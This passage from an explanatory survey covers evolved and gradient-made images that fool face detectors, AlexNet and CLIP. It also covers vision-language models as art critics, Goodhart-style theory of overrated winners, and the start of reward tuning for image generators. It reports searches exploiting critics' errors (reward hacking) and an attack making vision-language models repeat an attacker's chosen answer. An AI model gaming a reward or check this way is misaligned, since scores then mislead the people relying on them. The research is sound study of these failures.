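These results fit the looser sense of reward hacking but don't clearly meet Laidlaw and colleagues' criterion, because viewers liked the evolved images about as much as the random ones. The generator may have kept the evolved images from getting worse. It learned from artworks and tends to produce pictures that look like art, so the kind of static that filled the evo::art images was probably hard to produce.

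### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model can act as the critic without being trained on the artist's choices. The artist writes a prompt describing what to look for, and the model judges the images.

Banarse, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution & Foundation*, used Google's Gemini to select 3D forms. They first showed it between 2 and 12 images at once and asked it to pick the best, repeating the test 20 times with the images shuffled. Gemini tended to choose the earliest images and, with 12 to choose from, seemed to overlook some of the later ones. Rearranging the prompt reduced this bias but didn't remove it for any set larger than two, so the researchers switched to pairs. In each generation, 16 forms competed in eight pairs, and the eight winners each produced one mutated copy.

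Position bias makes selection less accurate, but forms can't evolve to exploit it because a form's offspring don't inherit its place in the list. If the order is random, the bias only adds noise.

In 2026, Krol and McCormack, in *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, compared scoring images one at a time with judging them in pairs. An artist supplied a program that makes abstract line drawings from 17 adjustable parameters. The first critic, CLIP-IQA, uses a model that represents pictures and text in the same mathematical space. It measures how similar an image is to the phrase "good design" (*s*₁) and to "bad design" (*s*₂), and then computes

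score = *e*^*s*₁ / (*e*^*s*₁ + *e*^*s*₂)

An image equally similar to both phrases gets 0.5. The second critic, Qwen3-VL-8B, receives two drawings and a prompt in which the artist tells it to judge as an experienced art critic. It describes each drawing, gives a reason and names a winner or a draw. A rating system designed for competitive games turns the results into a ranking.

Before running any evolution, Krol and McCormack had the artist make 1,500 comparisons to rank 100 designs, and checked each critic's ranking against the artist's. The last three columns of the table below show how many designs the critic's and artist's top 5, top 10 and top 20 have in common, calculated from the published overlap scores. The bottom row shows the expected average for a random ranking.

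| Ranking method | Rank correlation with artist | Shared in top 5 | Shared in top 10 | Shared in top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-IQA | 0.79 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Qwen, in pairs | 0.80 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Best complexity formula | 0.43 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Random | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 4 |

Both critics' judgements of the 100 designs had a correlation of about 0.8 with the artist's, but the critics picked out the artist's ten favourites no better than chance. The set included random designs, which were often messy, and others already known to be good. A critic can get a high correlation on such a set mainly by telling messy designs from structured ones. That helps at the start of a search, but once the messy designs are gone, the critic has to choose among good ones.

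The artist then used both critics to evolve new designs. CLIP-IQA was hard to steer. Replacing the standard phrases with "insect-like form" and "not insect-like form" made little visible difference and produced nothing like an insect. CLIP-IQA also scored one poor design 0.86 and a better one 0.84. Mistakes like this let weak designs survive into the next generation.

The artist preferred Qwen, which followed the prompt more closely and found several designs that seemed artistically useful. A prompt for butterflies produced shapes that resembled them, although the art-critic prompt generally worked better than naming a particular form. But Qwen was much slower, taking about 16 minutes on one graphics processor to judge all 4,950 pairs of the 100 designs, while CLIP-IQA took less than a second. Judging only half the pairs lowered the correlation from 0.80 to 0.79.

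After several generations, however, Qwen often led the search to drawings that were too dark and dense, and telling it to avoid dense designs didn't fully solve the problem. This is one artist's account, with no figure for how many runs went wrong. Krol and McCormack note that comparing each design with many others reduces the effect of any single misjudgement. More comparisons can't correct a consistent bias, though, because darkness that helps a drawing win one comparison will probably help it win the others.

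## Object detectors and classifiers as the target: fooling images

A critic that recognises objects is easier to check than one that scores beauty. Anyone can see whether an image the critic accepts as a face looks like one, but people can reasonably disagree about whether an image deserved a high score for beauty. Researchers have evolved images against face detectors, neural networks that classify photographs, and models that match pictures to text.

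### Breeding faces for a face detector

In *Expression-Based Evolution of Faces* (2012), Machado, Correia and Romero set out to evolve human faces from expression trees, which normally produce abstract images. Their critic was an off-the-shelf face detector from the OpenCV software library.

The detector slides a small window across the image, then enlarges the window and starts again. Each window has to pass a series of tests called stages. A stage compares the brightness of neighbouring rectangles, since eyes, for example, are usually darker than cheeks. The detector rejects a window as soon as its result falls below a stage's threshold, and reports a face if the window passes every stage.

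A yes or no gives evolution very little to work with. Almost every early image gets a no, so selection can't favour the ones that came closest. Machado, Correia and Romero therefore built a graded score from the detector's internal results:

fitness = Σ (*d*ᵢ × *i*) + 10 × *n*

Here *n* is the number of stages the image passed, and *d*ᵢ is the largest margin by which it cleared the threshold of stage *i*. An image that passes three stages by margins of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 scores 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 30 = 31.2. Passing a fourth stage would add at least 10. Larger margins can still raise the score after an image has passed every stage, so evolution keeps favouring more strongly marked features.

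Machado and colleagues used three versions of the detector and ran evolution 30 times with each, with 50 images per generation for 100 generations. All 90 runs produced images that the detector accepted as faces, but the researchers judged that only 14 runs produced anything that looked like a face. Some of those images resembled African masks or cartoon characters, and several colleagues recognised the comic-book hero Wolverine. The researchers wrote that evolution had found "shortcuts" in most of the other runs.

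In *Evolving Figurative Images Using Expression-Based Evolutionary Art* (2013), Correia, Machado and colleagues repeated the experiment with four kinds of object and twice as many images per generation. They trained the breast and leaf detectors themselves.

| Object | Runs | Runs that satisfied the detector | Runs that resembled the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 30 | 30 | 6 |
| Lips | 30 | 30 | 5 |
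| Breasts | 30 | 30 | 4 |
| Leaves | 30 | 30 | 4 |
| Total | 120 | 120 | 19 |

About 16% of the runs produced a likeness, almost the same share as in 2012. The researchers had expected their system's functions to make images of breasts fairly easy to evolve, so they were surprised that so few of those runs succeeded.

The two homemade detectors each had 30 stages, and the training settings allowed each stage to pass at most half of the negative examples that reached it. All 30 together would then pass fewer than one negative window in a billion (0.5³⁰). A run scored only about 10,000 images, so even with thousands of windows per image, a random search through pictures like the negative examples would rarely have found a false match. But the graded score let evolution clear the stages one at a time, building on each success. The evolved patterns also differed from the negative examples, which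 came from web searches and a standard image collection, so the one-in-a-billion figure may not have applied to them.

Correia and colleagues argue that their fitness formula didn't cause the problem and that a different formula couldn't solve it, because the false matches are the detector's errors. Several of the images that didn't look like faces also passed commercial face detectors, though the researchers don't report how many. A different formula might still change how often evolution produces such an image.

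They suggest changing the detector instead. A general face detector has to find faces of every size, in poor light and against cluttered backgrounds, so it may accept an image with only a few facial features. A detector trained only on clear, iconic faces would miss many real ones but might be a better critic for evolution, though they did not test this. In *Improving Face Detection*, also from 2012, Machado, Correia and Romero added hundreds of evolved false faces to a detector's training data to reduce its errors.

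Even the successful images tended to exaggerate the object's main features, like caricatures or logos, which fits a scoring formula that rewards wide margins. The researchers welcomed the exaggeration because they wanted to use the images in art and design.

### Neural networks that recognise digits and photographs

The detectors in these experiments relied on simple contrasts in brightness. Deep neural networks learn their own features from examples, and by 2014 they were close to human accuracy on some recognition tasks. Nguyen and colleagues used two of them as critics. LeNet was trained to classify handwritten digits on the 60,000 training images in the MNIST collection, and it misclassified fewer than 1% of test digits. AlexNet was trained to sort photographs into 1,000 classes on the 1.3 million images in the ImageNet collection, and its top-ranked class was wrong 42.6% of the time.

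An image's fitness was the network's confidence that the image belonged to a given class. Each run evolved images for all the classes together, using MAP-Elites to keep the best image found for each class.

The researchers "had hoped the resultant images would be recognizable" and were not looking for errors. They had some reason for this hope, because users of the website Picbreeder had already bred CPPN images that looked like familiar objects. AlexNet's top label for these images was often related to the name the user had given them.

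Starting from random pixels, every run took fewer than 50 generations to produce images that LeNet classified as each of the ten digits with at least 99.99% confidence. The images looked like static. CPPN images reached the same confidence after only a few generations, and although they contained more strokes, they still didn't look like digits. Across separate runs, images for the digit 1 tended to have vertical bars, and images for 2 tended to have a horizontal bar in the lower half.

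Nguyen and colleagues thought LeNet might be easy to fool because it was trained on a small dataset, so they tested AlexNet next. The next table compares AlexNet's confidence on the evolved images with its confidence on 50,000 real photographs it had not trained on.

| Images | Generations | AlexNet's median confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved as raw pixels | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| Evolved as CPPNs | 5,000 | 88.11% |
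| All real photographs | – | 60.3% |
| Photographs it classified correctly | – | 86.7% |
| Photographs it classified wrongly | – | 33.7% |

When Nguyen and colleagues evolved raw pixels against AlexNet, the scores were mostly low, although 45 classes had images with at least 99% confidence. Those results alone might have made AlexNet look fairly robust. The CPPN runs found high-scoring images for most classes using the same network and a quarter of the generations, so the low scores for raw pixels had mainly reflected a weak search. A critic that withstands one kind of search may therefore fail against another.

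The comparison with photographs is somewhat uneven, because each evolved image was the best of a great many attempts and the photographs were not selected this way. Still, it shows that a high score from AlexNet was not enough to tell a fooling image from a photograph of the real thing.

### Why dogs and cats scored lower

CPPN evolution did worse on one block of classes, which contained the dogs and cats. AlexNet turns its internal score *z* for each class into a confidence with the softmax formula, which CLIP-IQA applies to just two phrases:

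confidence in class *k* = *e*^*z*ₖ / Σⱼ *e*^*z*ⱼ

The sum runs over all 1,000 classes, so the confidences add up to 100%, and raising one lowers the total for the others. If an image gets a score of 10 for one dog breed and 0 for every other class, the confidence in that breed is about 96%. If a second breed also gets 10, the confidence in each falls to about 49%. To get high confidence for one breed, an image therefore needs more than general dog-like features. It needs features that distinguish, for example, a Japanese spaniel from a Blenheim spaniel.

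Nguyen and colleagues offer this competition between similar classes as one explanation. Another is that ImageNet contains so many photographs of dogs and cats that AlexNet learned to recognise them better than other things. Both could be true. The first would be a reason to prefer critics that choose among many similar classes, and the second would be a reason to prefer critics trained on more data.

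### What the images contained

The high-scoring CPPN images contained features of their target classes. The starfish image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, the baseball image had red stitching on white, and the remote control image had a grid of buttons. A few images, including the bagel, strawberry and digital clock, resembled their class once the viewer knew what it was. Evolution only had to produce features that distinguished a class from the others, so a starfish image could score highly without arms if the colours were right.

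Separate runs often produced images with different features for the same class. Within a run, images for related classes tended to share a design. For example, one type of image scored well for three kinds of lizard, and another scored well for three kinds of small, fluffy dog.

Many images also repeated the same element. CPPNs produce repetition easily, so the copies might have come from the encoding alone. To check, Nguyen and colleagues removed some of the copies by hand and scored the images again. AlexNet's confidence often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising the score in those cases. They concluded that the network relied more on local details than on an object's overall structure. A real remote control has a limited number of buttons, and a critic that took this into account should have lowered its score for an image with far too many. The small drops suggest that one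 or a few copies accounted for most of the score and that repetition added a little more.

Later studies disagreed about how unrecognisable the images were. *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, a 2019 study, showed 200 people 48 evolved images that had fooled AlexNet. Each image came with AlexNet's label and another taken at random from the other images, and people could often tell which was AlexNet's. A reply published in 2020, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that people's agreement with AlexNet was weak and varied greatly across people and images. It attributed this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, and found that it fell to near chance with better controls.

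The two findings can be reconciled. Someone choosing between "starfish" and "bagel" for an orange and blue pattern can get it right from the colours alone, but might not call the picture a starfish without being given the word. Users of an image generator usually want a picture they can recognise without such a hint.

Although the images failed as pictures of starfish and baseballs, some people liked them as abstract art. Nguyen and colleagues entered a selection of them in a juried student exhibition at the University of Wyoming, which accepted 35.5% of submissions. The jury accepted them and gave them an award.

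### Following the gradient instead

Nguyen and colleagues also produced fooling images without evolution. They began with the average of all ImageNet images, added a little noise, and used gradient ascent to raise AlexNet's confidence in a chosen class to 99.99%. Most of the resulting images were unrecognisable, and they looked different from both kinds of evolved image.

They then added terms or steps that constrained the image, a technique called regularisation. In the simplest version, they multiplied the image's difference from the average by 0.99 at every step, so only features that kept contributing to the score stayed strong. Average confidence fell slightly, to 98.6%, and the images became more recognisable. In another version, they blurred the image a little after each step. With stronger blurring and smaller steps, many classes never reached 99% confidence, but some of the pictures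 were clearer.

Simonyan and colleagues had obtained recognisable dog faces and fox ears with a similar method, but they did not report the network's confidence. The replication shows that image clarity and a high confidence score conflict to some extent, because the researchers had to accept a slightly lower score to get a clearer picture.

### One image for many descriptions

AlexNet could only score images for a fixed list of classes. CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021 and which CLIP-IQA builds on, can score an image against any text. It compares a list of numbers for the picture, *g*, with one for the text, *f*:

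score = (*g* · *f*) / (|*g*| |*f*|)

The score is the cosine of the angle between the picture's vector and the text's vector, so 1 means they point in the same direction and 0 means they are at right angles. In practice, even a picture and an accurate caption score only about 0.3, or roughly 73 degrees. Researchers call this separation between pictures and texts the modality gap. It leaves a lot of room for an artificial image to score higher than any real one.

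In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023), Freiberger, Kun and colleagues made single images that match many texts at once. For one experiment, they chose the titles and artists of ten famous paintings, including the *Mona Lisa* and *Guernica*. An image's fitness was its lowest score on any of the ten. Unlike an average, the lowest score rises only when the worst match improves.

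They evolved one image as a short code, much as Hall and Yaman did, and used the decoder from Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image generator, to turn the code into a picture. The search therefore had to set only 7,056 numbers instead of 338,688. The search algorithm, CMA-ES, draws a batch of candidates from a region of possible codes, then shifts and reshapes the region towards those that scored best. The search ran for 18,000 rounds of about 31 candidates each, testing more than half a million images without access to CLIP's inner workings.

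The real paintings scored between 0.27 and 0.33 on their own titles. The evolved image, which looked like none of them, scored between 0.32 and 0.38 and matched or beat the real painting on every title.

The researchers also made images by gradient ascent, starting from either random noise or an existing picture whose pixels could change only by a limited amount. In the table's second experiment, each method produced a single image for 25 ImageNet classes. The last two columns show how many real photographs scored lower than that image on their own class names.

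| Method | Scores on the ten paintings | Photographs outscored, 25 targeted classes | Photographs outscored, 975 other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution through the decoder | 0.32–0.38 | 97.92% | 74.02% |
| Gradient ascent from noise | 0.54–0.55 | 99.92% | 87.3% |
| Gradient ascent from a picture | 0.45–0.49 | 99.76% | 88.63% |

The evolved image outscored all but 26 of the 1,250 photographs in the targeted classes, which had 50 photographs each. It also scored well on classes not used in the search. In a separate test, Freiberger and colleagues used gradient ascent to make images that scored well on half of the words for kinds of dog, vegetable, motor vehicle or musical instrument. The images scored almost as well on most of the other half. An exploit found with a few prompts can therefore work on related prompts too.

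Stable Diffusion uses the decoder to make realistic pictures, but this didn't prevent fooling. The decoder can also turn unusual codes into unrecognisable pictures, and the search found such codes. The decoder did seem to make fooling harder, since the evolved image scored lower than the two made by gradient ascent, but the lower score may also be because evolution had no gradient to use.

To test whether the modality gap was involved, the researchers shifted CLIP's image and text vectors partway towards each other. The evolved image then outscored only 1.28% of the photographs in the targeted classes, down from 97.92%. A new image evolved against the adjusted model outscored 38.64% of them, so the adjustment made CLIP harder to fool but not immune.

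### Are newer models still fooled?

The original CLIP remains vulnerable. In *FoCLIP*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried the ten painting titles again with a better method. They used gradient ascent, starting from a picture of sunflowers, and penalised uneven scores across the titles and pixel values outside a set range. The resulting image averaged about 0.66 across the titles, twice what a typical painting scores for its own title. Converting such images to greyscale sharply lowered their scores, and Chen and colleagues used that drop to tell altered images from ordinary ones with 91% accuracy.

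Some newer models resist one version of the attack. *One Pic is All it Takes* (2025) tested document search systems, which compare a user's query with images of pages. With a CLIP model, one specially made image ranked first for every query. With two newer models, ColPali and GME-Qwen2-VL, such an image never ranked first, though it sometimes reached the top five. Both have a much smaller modality gap than CLIP, which fits Freiberger and colleagues' result.

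But after a search system finds a page, it passes the page to a vision-language model that writes the answer, and this model can fail too. The same kind of attack made every vision-language model tested repeat the attacker's chosen answer word for word for almost all queries. The attackers had access to the models' inner workings, which made this easier than evolving an image from scores alone. The result shows that a newer model may resist an optimised image when ranking pages and still be fooled when reading one.

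The encoding matters here too. In *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, Fort and Whitaker (2025) used CLIP models as the critic and gradient ascent as the search, and stored each image as a stack of layers. The coarsest layer is a single pixel, which sets the colour of the whole picture, and the finest is 224 × 224 pixels. The program enlarges all the layers to full size and adds them up. This makes broad shapes as easy to change as fine detail, which isn't the case when searching over separate pixels.

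Fort and Whitaker also scored many shifted and noisy copies of the image and combined three CLIP models. These steps gave the images some structure but no coherent subject until the layers were added, when they produced recognisable volcanic eruptions and views of Cambridge on a winter night. Optimising for CLIP's score can therefore lead to a good picture if the encoding makes such a picture easier to reach than static.

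The search still used some shortcuts. CLIP responds to written words, so an image can score higher if it contains text naming what it is supposed to show. To discourage this, Fort and Whitaker subtracted part of the image's similarity to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition" from its score. They did the same with "multiple exposure" to stop the search from overlaying several pictures.

### Vision-language models choosing the parents

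The closest recent counterpart to Nguyen and colleagues' CPPN experiment is *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026). The researchers rebuilt Picbreeder with vision-language models in place of its users and prompted the models to evolve images that resemble familiar objects. In each session, a model chose parents from 15 CPPN images at a time, and after 20 generations it published one image to a shared archive that later sessions could build on. Most experiments ran for 2,000 sessions.

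Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found recognisable images, including a car. This is clearly a better result than AlexNet produced as a critic, although the two procedures differ. AlexNet scored every image and the search tried to maximise that score, while Gemini only selected images from a small group, over fewer generations per session.

Other models did worse. The newer Gemini 3 Pro often got stuck on mushroom-like shapes. Two smaller Gemini models drifted towards dense, noisy patterns, and two Qwen3-VL models ended up producing only such patterns. One of the Qwen models was Qwen3-VL-8B, which also made Krol and McCormack's line drawings too dark and dense.

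Gemini 2.5 Pro also produced noise under some conditions. To make its choices more varied, Earle and colleagues gave it up to 1,000 personality descriptions, one per session. When they used all 1,000, uninterpretable patterns made up 10% to 20% of the archive. Earle and colleagues compare these patterns to Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images and suggest that a single pattern may satisfy many personalities, much as a CLIPMasterPrint matches many texts.

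They had not yet tested that idea. Some of the personalities liked abstract patterns, such as bad analogue television reception or images seen through a kaleidoscope. A simpler possibility is that a noisy pattern was a reasonable choice for those personalities, even though the main prompt asked for familiar objects.

The patterns did inflate one of the measures that Earle and colleagues used to judge the archives. To estimate how many different things an archive depicted, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro caption every image and measured how widely the captions varied in meaning. The archive with all the noise scored highest, at 0.734, compared with 0.730 for the archive made by Picbreeder's human users. Earle and colleagues found the human archive more diverse and evocative, but the model had captioned the meaningless patterns in so many different ways that they counted as variety.

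## Why the highest-scoring image is often not a good one

Face detectors, photograph classifiers and CLIP work quite differently, yet searches against all three ended on images that scored very well and looked like nothing in particular. This happens partly because a critic has to score every image the search produces, including kinds missing from its training data. Another reason, purely statistical, is that the highest-scoring image is usually one the critic has overrated.

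### Images that belong to neither group

In 2007, Machado and colleagues trained a neural network to tell famous paintings from images that NEvAr had generated, then evolved new images that the network would classify as paintings. They point out that the network also has to classify images that resemble neither training set. Training doesn't determine how it classifies those, so it will sometimes label them as paintings.

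Their simplified example describes each image by two numbers, *x* and *y*. The paintings cluster around (4, 3) and the generated images around (6, 4). A network could separate them by classifying any image with *x* of at most 5.5 as a painting. But that rule also accepts an image at (0, 10), about 8.1 units from the centre of the paintings. The generated images it rejects are only about 2.2 units from that centre.

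The rule ignores *y*, because *x* is enough to separate the two clusters. Machado and colleagues call *y* a free variable, meaning it can take any value without affecting the result. The search can also overshoot on *x*, passing the paintings at 4 and ending up at 1. Their critic network took 41 measurements of each image, which left far more room for both kinds of error.

A later test on their network fits this account. The works it most often misjudged were unusual for the collection, such as a pencil drawing, a sculpture and a stereoscopic picture, rather than paintings that look computer-generated. The generated images it most often took for paintings were also uncommon.

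### A confident label for an improbable image

Nguyen and colleagues give a similar argument as their leading explanation for fooling images. AlexNet is a discriminative model, so it estimates p(label | image), the probability of a label given the image. The kind of generative model they have in mind also estimates p(image), the probability of that image occurring. p(label | image) can be close to 1 even when p(image) is tiny.

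Bayes' rule shows why. If paintings and generated images are equally common, then

p(painting | image) = p(image | painting) / [p(image | painting) + p(image | generated)]

Suppose an image has a probability of 10⁻¹² among paintings and 10⁻¹⁵ among generated images. It would almost never occur in either group, but the formula gives a 99.9% probability that it is a painting, because the result depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities.

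The same thing happens in the two-number example. Leaving *y* aside, suppose *x* follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, centred on 4 for paintings and 6 for generated images. For each value of *x*, the table gives the probability that an image is a painting and how common paintings are compared with their peak at 4.

| *x* | Probability of being a painting | Frequency of such paintings, relative to the peak |
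|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 0.61 |
| 4 | 88% | 1 |
| 2 | 99.8% | 0.14 |
| 0 | 99.995% | 0.0003 |

These probabilities are correct if every image belongs to one of the two groups. Paintings are extremely rare at *x* = 0, but confidence is highest there because generated images are even rarer. A search that maximises this confidence will continue past the typical paintings.

Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a generative model might be harder to fool, because it could discount a confident label when it assigns the image a low probability. They couldn't test the idea because generative models of the time could not handle images as complex as ImageNet's. By 2018, other researchers had found that generative models can also assign high probability to images unlike their training data. Even with accurate probabilities, this approach would penalize truly original pictures, because they are improbable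 too.

### Confidence that grows with distance

This overconfidence is mathematically guaranteed for one common type of network. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. These networks divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every class score changes at a constant rate.

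The proof multiplies all of an image's pixel values by a larger and larger number. Beyond some point, the input stays in a single region. The class whose score grows fastest there keeps increasing its lead over the other classes, so its softmax confidence approaches 100%. With two classes, a lead of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, a lead of 5 gives 99.3% and a lead of 10 gives 99.995%. Under a very mild condition on the network, this happens for almost every starting image.

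The theorem doesn't apply directly to real images, because their pixel values have a limited range. Hein and colleagues tested whether the effect survives within that range. They scaled up random noise until a network was 99.9% confident about it, then set every out-of-range pixel to the nearest allowed value. Each of four ordinary networks was still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

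They also compared the networks' confidence on blurred random noise before and after a gradient ascent search that could change each pixel by up to 30% of the brightness range.

| Network trained on | Average confidence on new images of the same kind | On noise | On noise after the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, handwritten digits | 99.1% | 46.3% | 100% |
| SVHN, house numbers | 98.0% | 72.0% | 100% |
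| CIFAR-10, photographs in 10 classes | 94.9% | 82.5% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100, photographs in 100 classes | 75.1% | 61.4% | 100% |

On MNIST, confidence was at first an excellent way to reject noise. When a real digit was paired at random with a noise image, the digit had the higher confidence 99.8% of the time. After the search, that figure fell to 3.1%. Testing the critic only on random noise would not have revealed this failure.

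Some classifiers don't become more confident as an image gets farther from their training examples. A radial basis function network, for example, scores an image by how close it is to those examples. Far from all of them, its confidence approaches an even split, such as 10% for each of ten classes. Hein and colleagues considered designing neural networks with a similar guarantee an important open problem.

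### The winner is usually overrated

A critic can also mislead a search among ordinary images. Suppose each score is the image's true quality plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41.

The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is 3.24 on average. The scores have a standard deviation of 1.41, so the highest score among 1,000 images is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 on average. Quality and error have the same variance, so each contributes half of that score on average. The highest-scoring image therefore has a true quality of about 2.3, while the best image in the pool has a quality of about 3.2.

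*Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of artificial agents, calls this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being good once people make it a target. Choosing basketball players by height alone is another example of regressional Goodhart, because height is only partly correlated with skill. The image at (0, 10) illustrates what *Embedded Agency* calls extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation goes beyond the range where score and quality are correlated. The difference between the two resembles that between interpolation and extrapolation.

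Regressional Goodhart by itself makes the winner disappointing but doesn't make the search harmful. A quality of 2.3 is still far above the average of 0, and scoring more images would raise it further. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, give a formula for normally distributed quality and error that also covers cases where the two are related. Among images that score above a high threshold *m*, the average quality is approximately

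*m* × (*a* + *c*) / (*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

Here *a* is the variance of quality, *b* is the variance of the error, and *c* is their covariance, which is positive if better images tend to get larger errors. When *a* and *b* are 1 and *c* is 0, the result is half of *m*, as in the example.

The result is positive whenever *a* + *c* is positive, which is also the condition for the score to correlate with quality. So if quality and error were jointly normal, choosing more strictly by any correlated score would keep improving the images. This kind of selection couldn't produce reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it, which requires the relationship between score and quality to change at the extremes.

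### When the largest errors decide the winner

Heavy-tailed errors, in which extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve, are one way this can happen. For example, the error might exceed 10 for one image in 100 and 100 for one in 10,000. The table compares errors like these with normally distributed ones. Quality is normally distributed in both cases, and all figures are approximate averages.

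| Images scored | Best quality in the pool | Winner's quality, normal errors | Winner's quality, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 3.4 | Less than 0.01 |

When a critic's errors are heavy-tailed, the highest-scoring image is almost always the one with the biggest error, and its quality hardly matters. Scoring more images makes this worse. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if such errors are independent of quality, and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the average quality of images scoring above a threshold approaches that of images picked at random as the threshold rises. If the errors have light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead keeps rising with the threshold.

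*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, where pushing the score too far is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form in which the critic tends to overrate the worst images most. Quality in their example can't fall below 0 and averages 1 before selection. With one choice of settings, images that score above 100 have an average quality of about 0.0001.

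Even without heavy tails, errors can give mediocre images the highest scores. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the critic's errors average zero at every level of quality. It makes errors only on middling images, those within one standard deviation of the average, and these errors have a standard deviation of 2. Only about 3 images in 100,000 have a true quality above 4, but nearly 2 in 100 are middling images that score above 4 by chance. However high the threshold, the images that score above it have an average quality below 1. Kwa and colleagues say this average approaches 0 as the threshold rises, but their numbers give a limit of 1.

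Kwa and colleagues also examined two language reward models and found that their scores mostly looked light-tailed. In earlier experiments, tuning language models hard on small reward models had still made the output worse, and the researchers suspect that the reward models' errors depended on the output's quality. Something similar seems likely for many image critics. A classifier's confidence can't exceed 100% and CLIP's score can't exceed 1, so neither can make the unlimited errors that the heavy-tail theorem requires, but both can still give their highest scores to images that are bad in ways they don't measure.

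These calculations treat the images as independent draws from a fixed pool. But evolution breeds each generation from the previous winners, so the offspring inherit the features that the critic overrated, and selection can exaggerate them. The search therefore reaches images that random sampling would almost never produce.

### Which exploit the search finds

A critic usually gives high scores to a great many images. In the two-number example, the rule accepts half of the plane, and where a search ends up within that half depends on how it moves.

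Suppose the score rises steadily as *x* falls, and the search starts among the generated images at (6, 4). Gradient ascent changes only *x*, so it passes through (4, 4) and (1, 4). If evolution can mutate *x* and *y* separately, *x* falls while *y* drifts at random. But an encoding may link the two, so that every mutation that lowers *x* by 1 also raises *y* by 1. Six of those mutations lead from (6, 4) to (0, 10).

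The experiments on real classifiers follow this pattern. Evolving pixels, evolving CPPNs and gradient ascent each produced a different kind of image against the same network. The CPPN runs on MNIST often produced similar patterns for 3 and 8. Nguyen and colleagues note that mirroring a 3 makes an 8, so the network may have learned features that the two digits share.

Nguyen and colleagues added noise to the starting image before gradient ascent, and different draws of that noise led to different final images for the same class. The noise was far too faint to notice, with a standard deviation of 1/255 of the brightness range.

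### Can people tell what the images are?

The argument so far depends on people seeing nothing in these images. Zhou and Firestone (*Humans can decipher adversarial images*) and Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (in their reply, *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*) disagreed about how far that is true. The table gives the average share of people's answers that matched the network's. The first four rows are from Zhou and Firestone's experiments, and the last two are from the reply.

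| Task | Chance | Agreement with the network |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between the network's label and a random one | 50% | 74% |
| Choose between the network's first and second choices | 50% | 62% |
| Choose from 48 labels | 2% | 10% |
| Match a label to one of eight images of static | 12.5% | 29% |
| Choose between the network's label and three random ones | 25% | 50% |
| Choose between the network's label and three that share visible features | 25% | 28.5% |

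People did better than chance in every row, but they usually disagreed with the network when they had many labels to choose from. For the 48-label task, Zhou and Firestone had emphasised that 88% of participants did better than chance. A participant had to match the network on only two of the 48 images to count. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of participants would have met this standard even if they were blindfolded.

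The last two rows show how much the answer depends on the alternatives. AlexNet classified an image containing a fluorescent orange curve as a volcano. "Volcano" is an easy guess if the other labels have nothing to do with orange curves, but a much harder one if they include "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". AlexNet had all of those labels available and was more than 99% confident.

Zhou and Firestone doubted that people truly recognised most of the images. In a preprint of *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, they compare the images to a cloud that resembles a dog but doesn't appear to be one. People can make that distinction, but a classifier has to pick the best label from its list.

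How well people can guess a network's label also depends on the image. When Dujmović and colleagues used gradient ascent to make new static-like images that fooled AlexNet and a newer network, people matched them to labels no better than chance. The researchers also compared CPPN images that AlexNet had put in the same class. People shown the images that others had judged most like the class agreed with the network well above chance, while a second group, shown those judged least like it, did worse than chance. AlexNet was equally confident about both sets, so its score did not indicate which of these top-scoring images people would recognise.

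In their final experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used 20 evolved images that at least nine out of ten networks had confidently given the same label. People choosing among similar-looking labels agreed with the networks less often than chance. The experiment shows that many networks can share a mistake, but not how often they do, because one of the researchers had first removed any images that did depict their label.

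## What image generators exploit when tuned on reward models

Most of the searches described so far changed one image at a time. Reward tuning instead adjusts a trained image generator so that its later pictures score higher with a critic called a reward model. Many of the exploits researchers have found this way resemble those in evolutionary art and fooling images. Measurements in both settings support a few of these parallels, while the others are only resemblances.

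### Prompt, image, score, update

Black and colleagues' method, DDPO, treats each step of a diffusion model as a decision. At each step, the network predicts a slightly cleaner picture, and the program adds a little random noise to it. Because the noise follows a bell curve, the program can calculate how probable the resulting picture was.

1. Prompt: choose prompts from a list, such as the names of 45 common animals.
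2. Image: generate 256 pictures in 50 steps each, keeping every intermediate version.
3. Score: let the reward model score each finished picture, then subtract the average score for that prompt and divide by the standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, is positive for pictures that beat their prompt's average.
4. Update: adjust the weights to make the steps behind pictures with a positive advantage more probable, and the steps behind the others less probable.

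The update follows the average, over all the pictures, of

*A* × Σₜ ∇ log *p*(*x*ₜ₋₁ | *x*ₜ, prompt)

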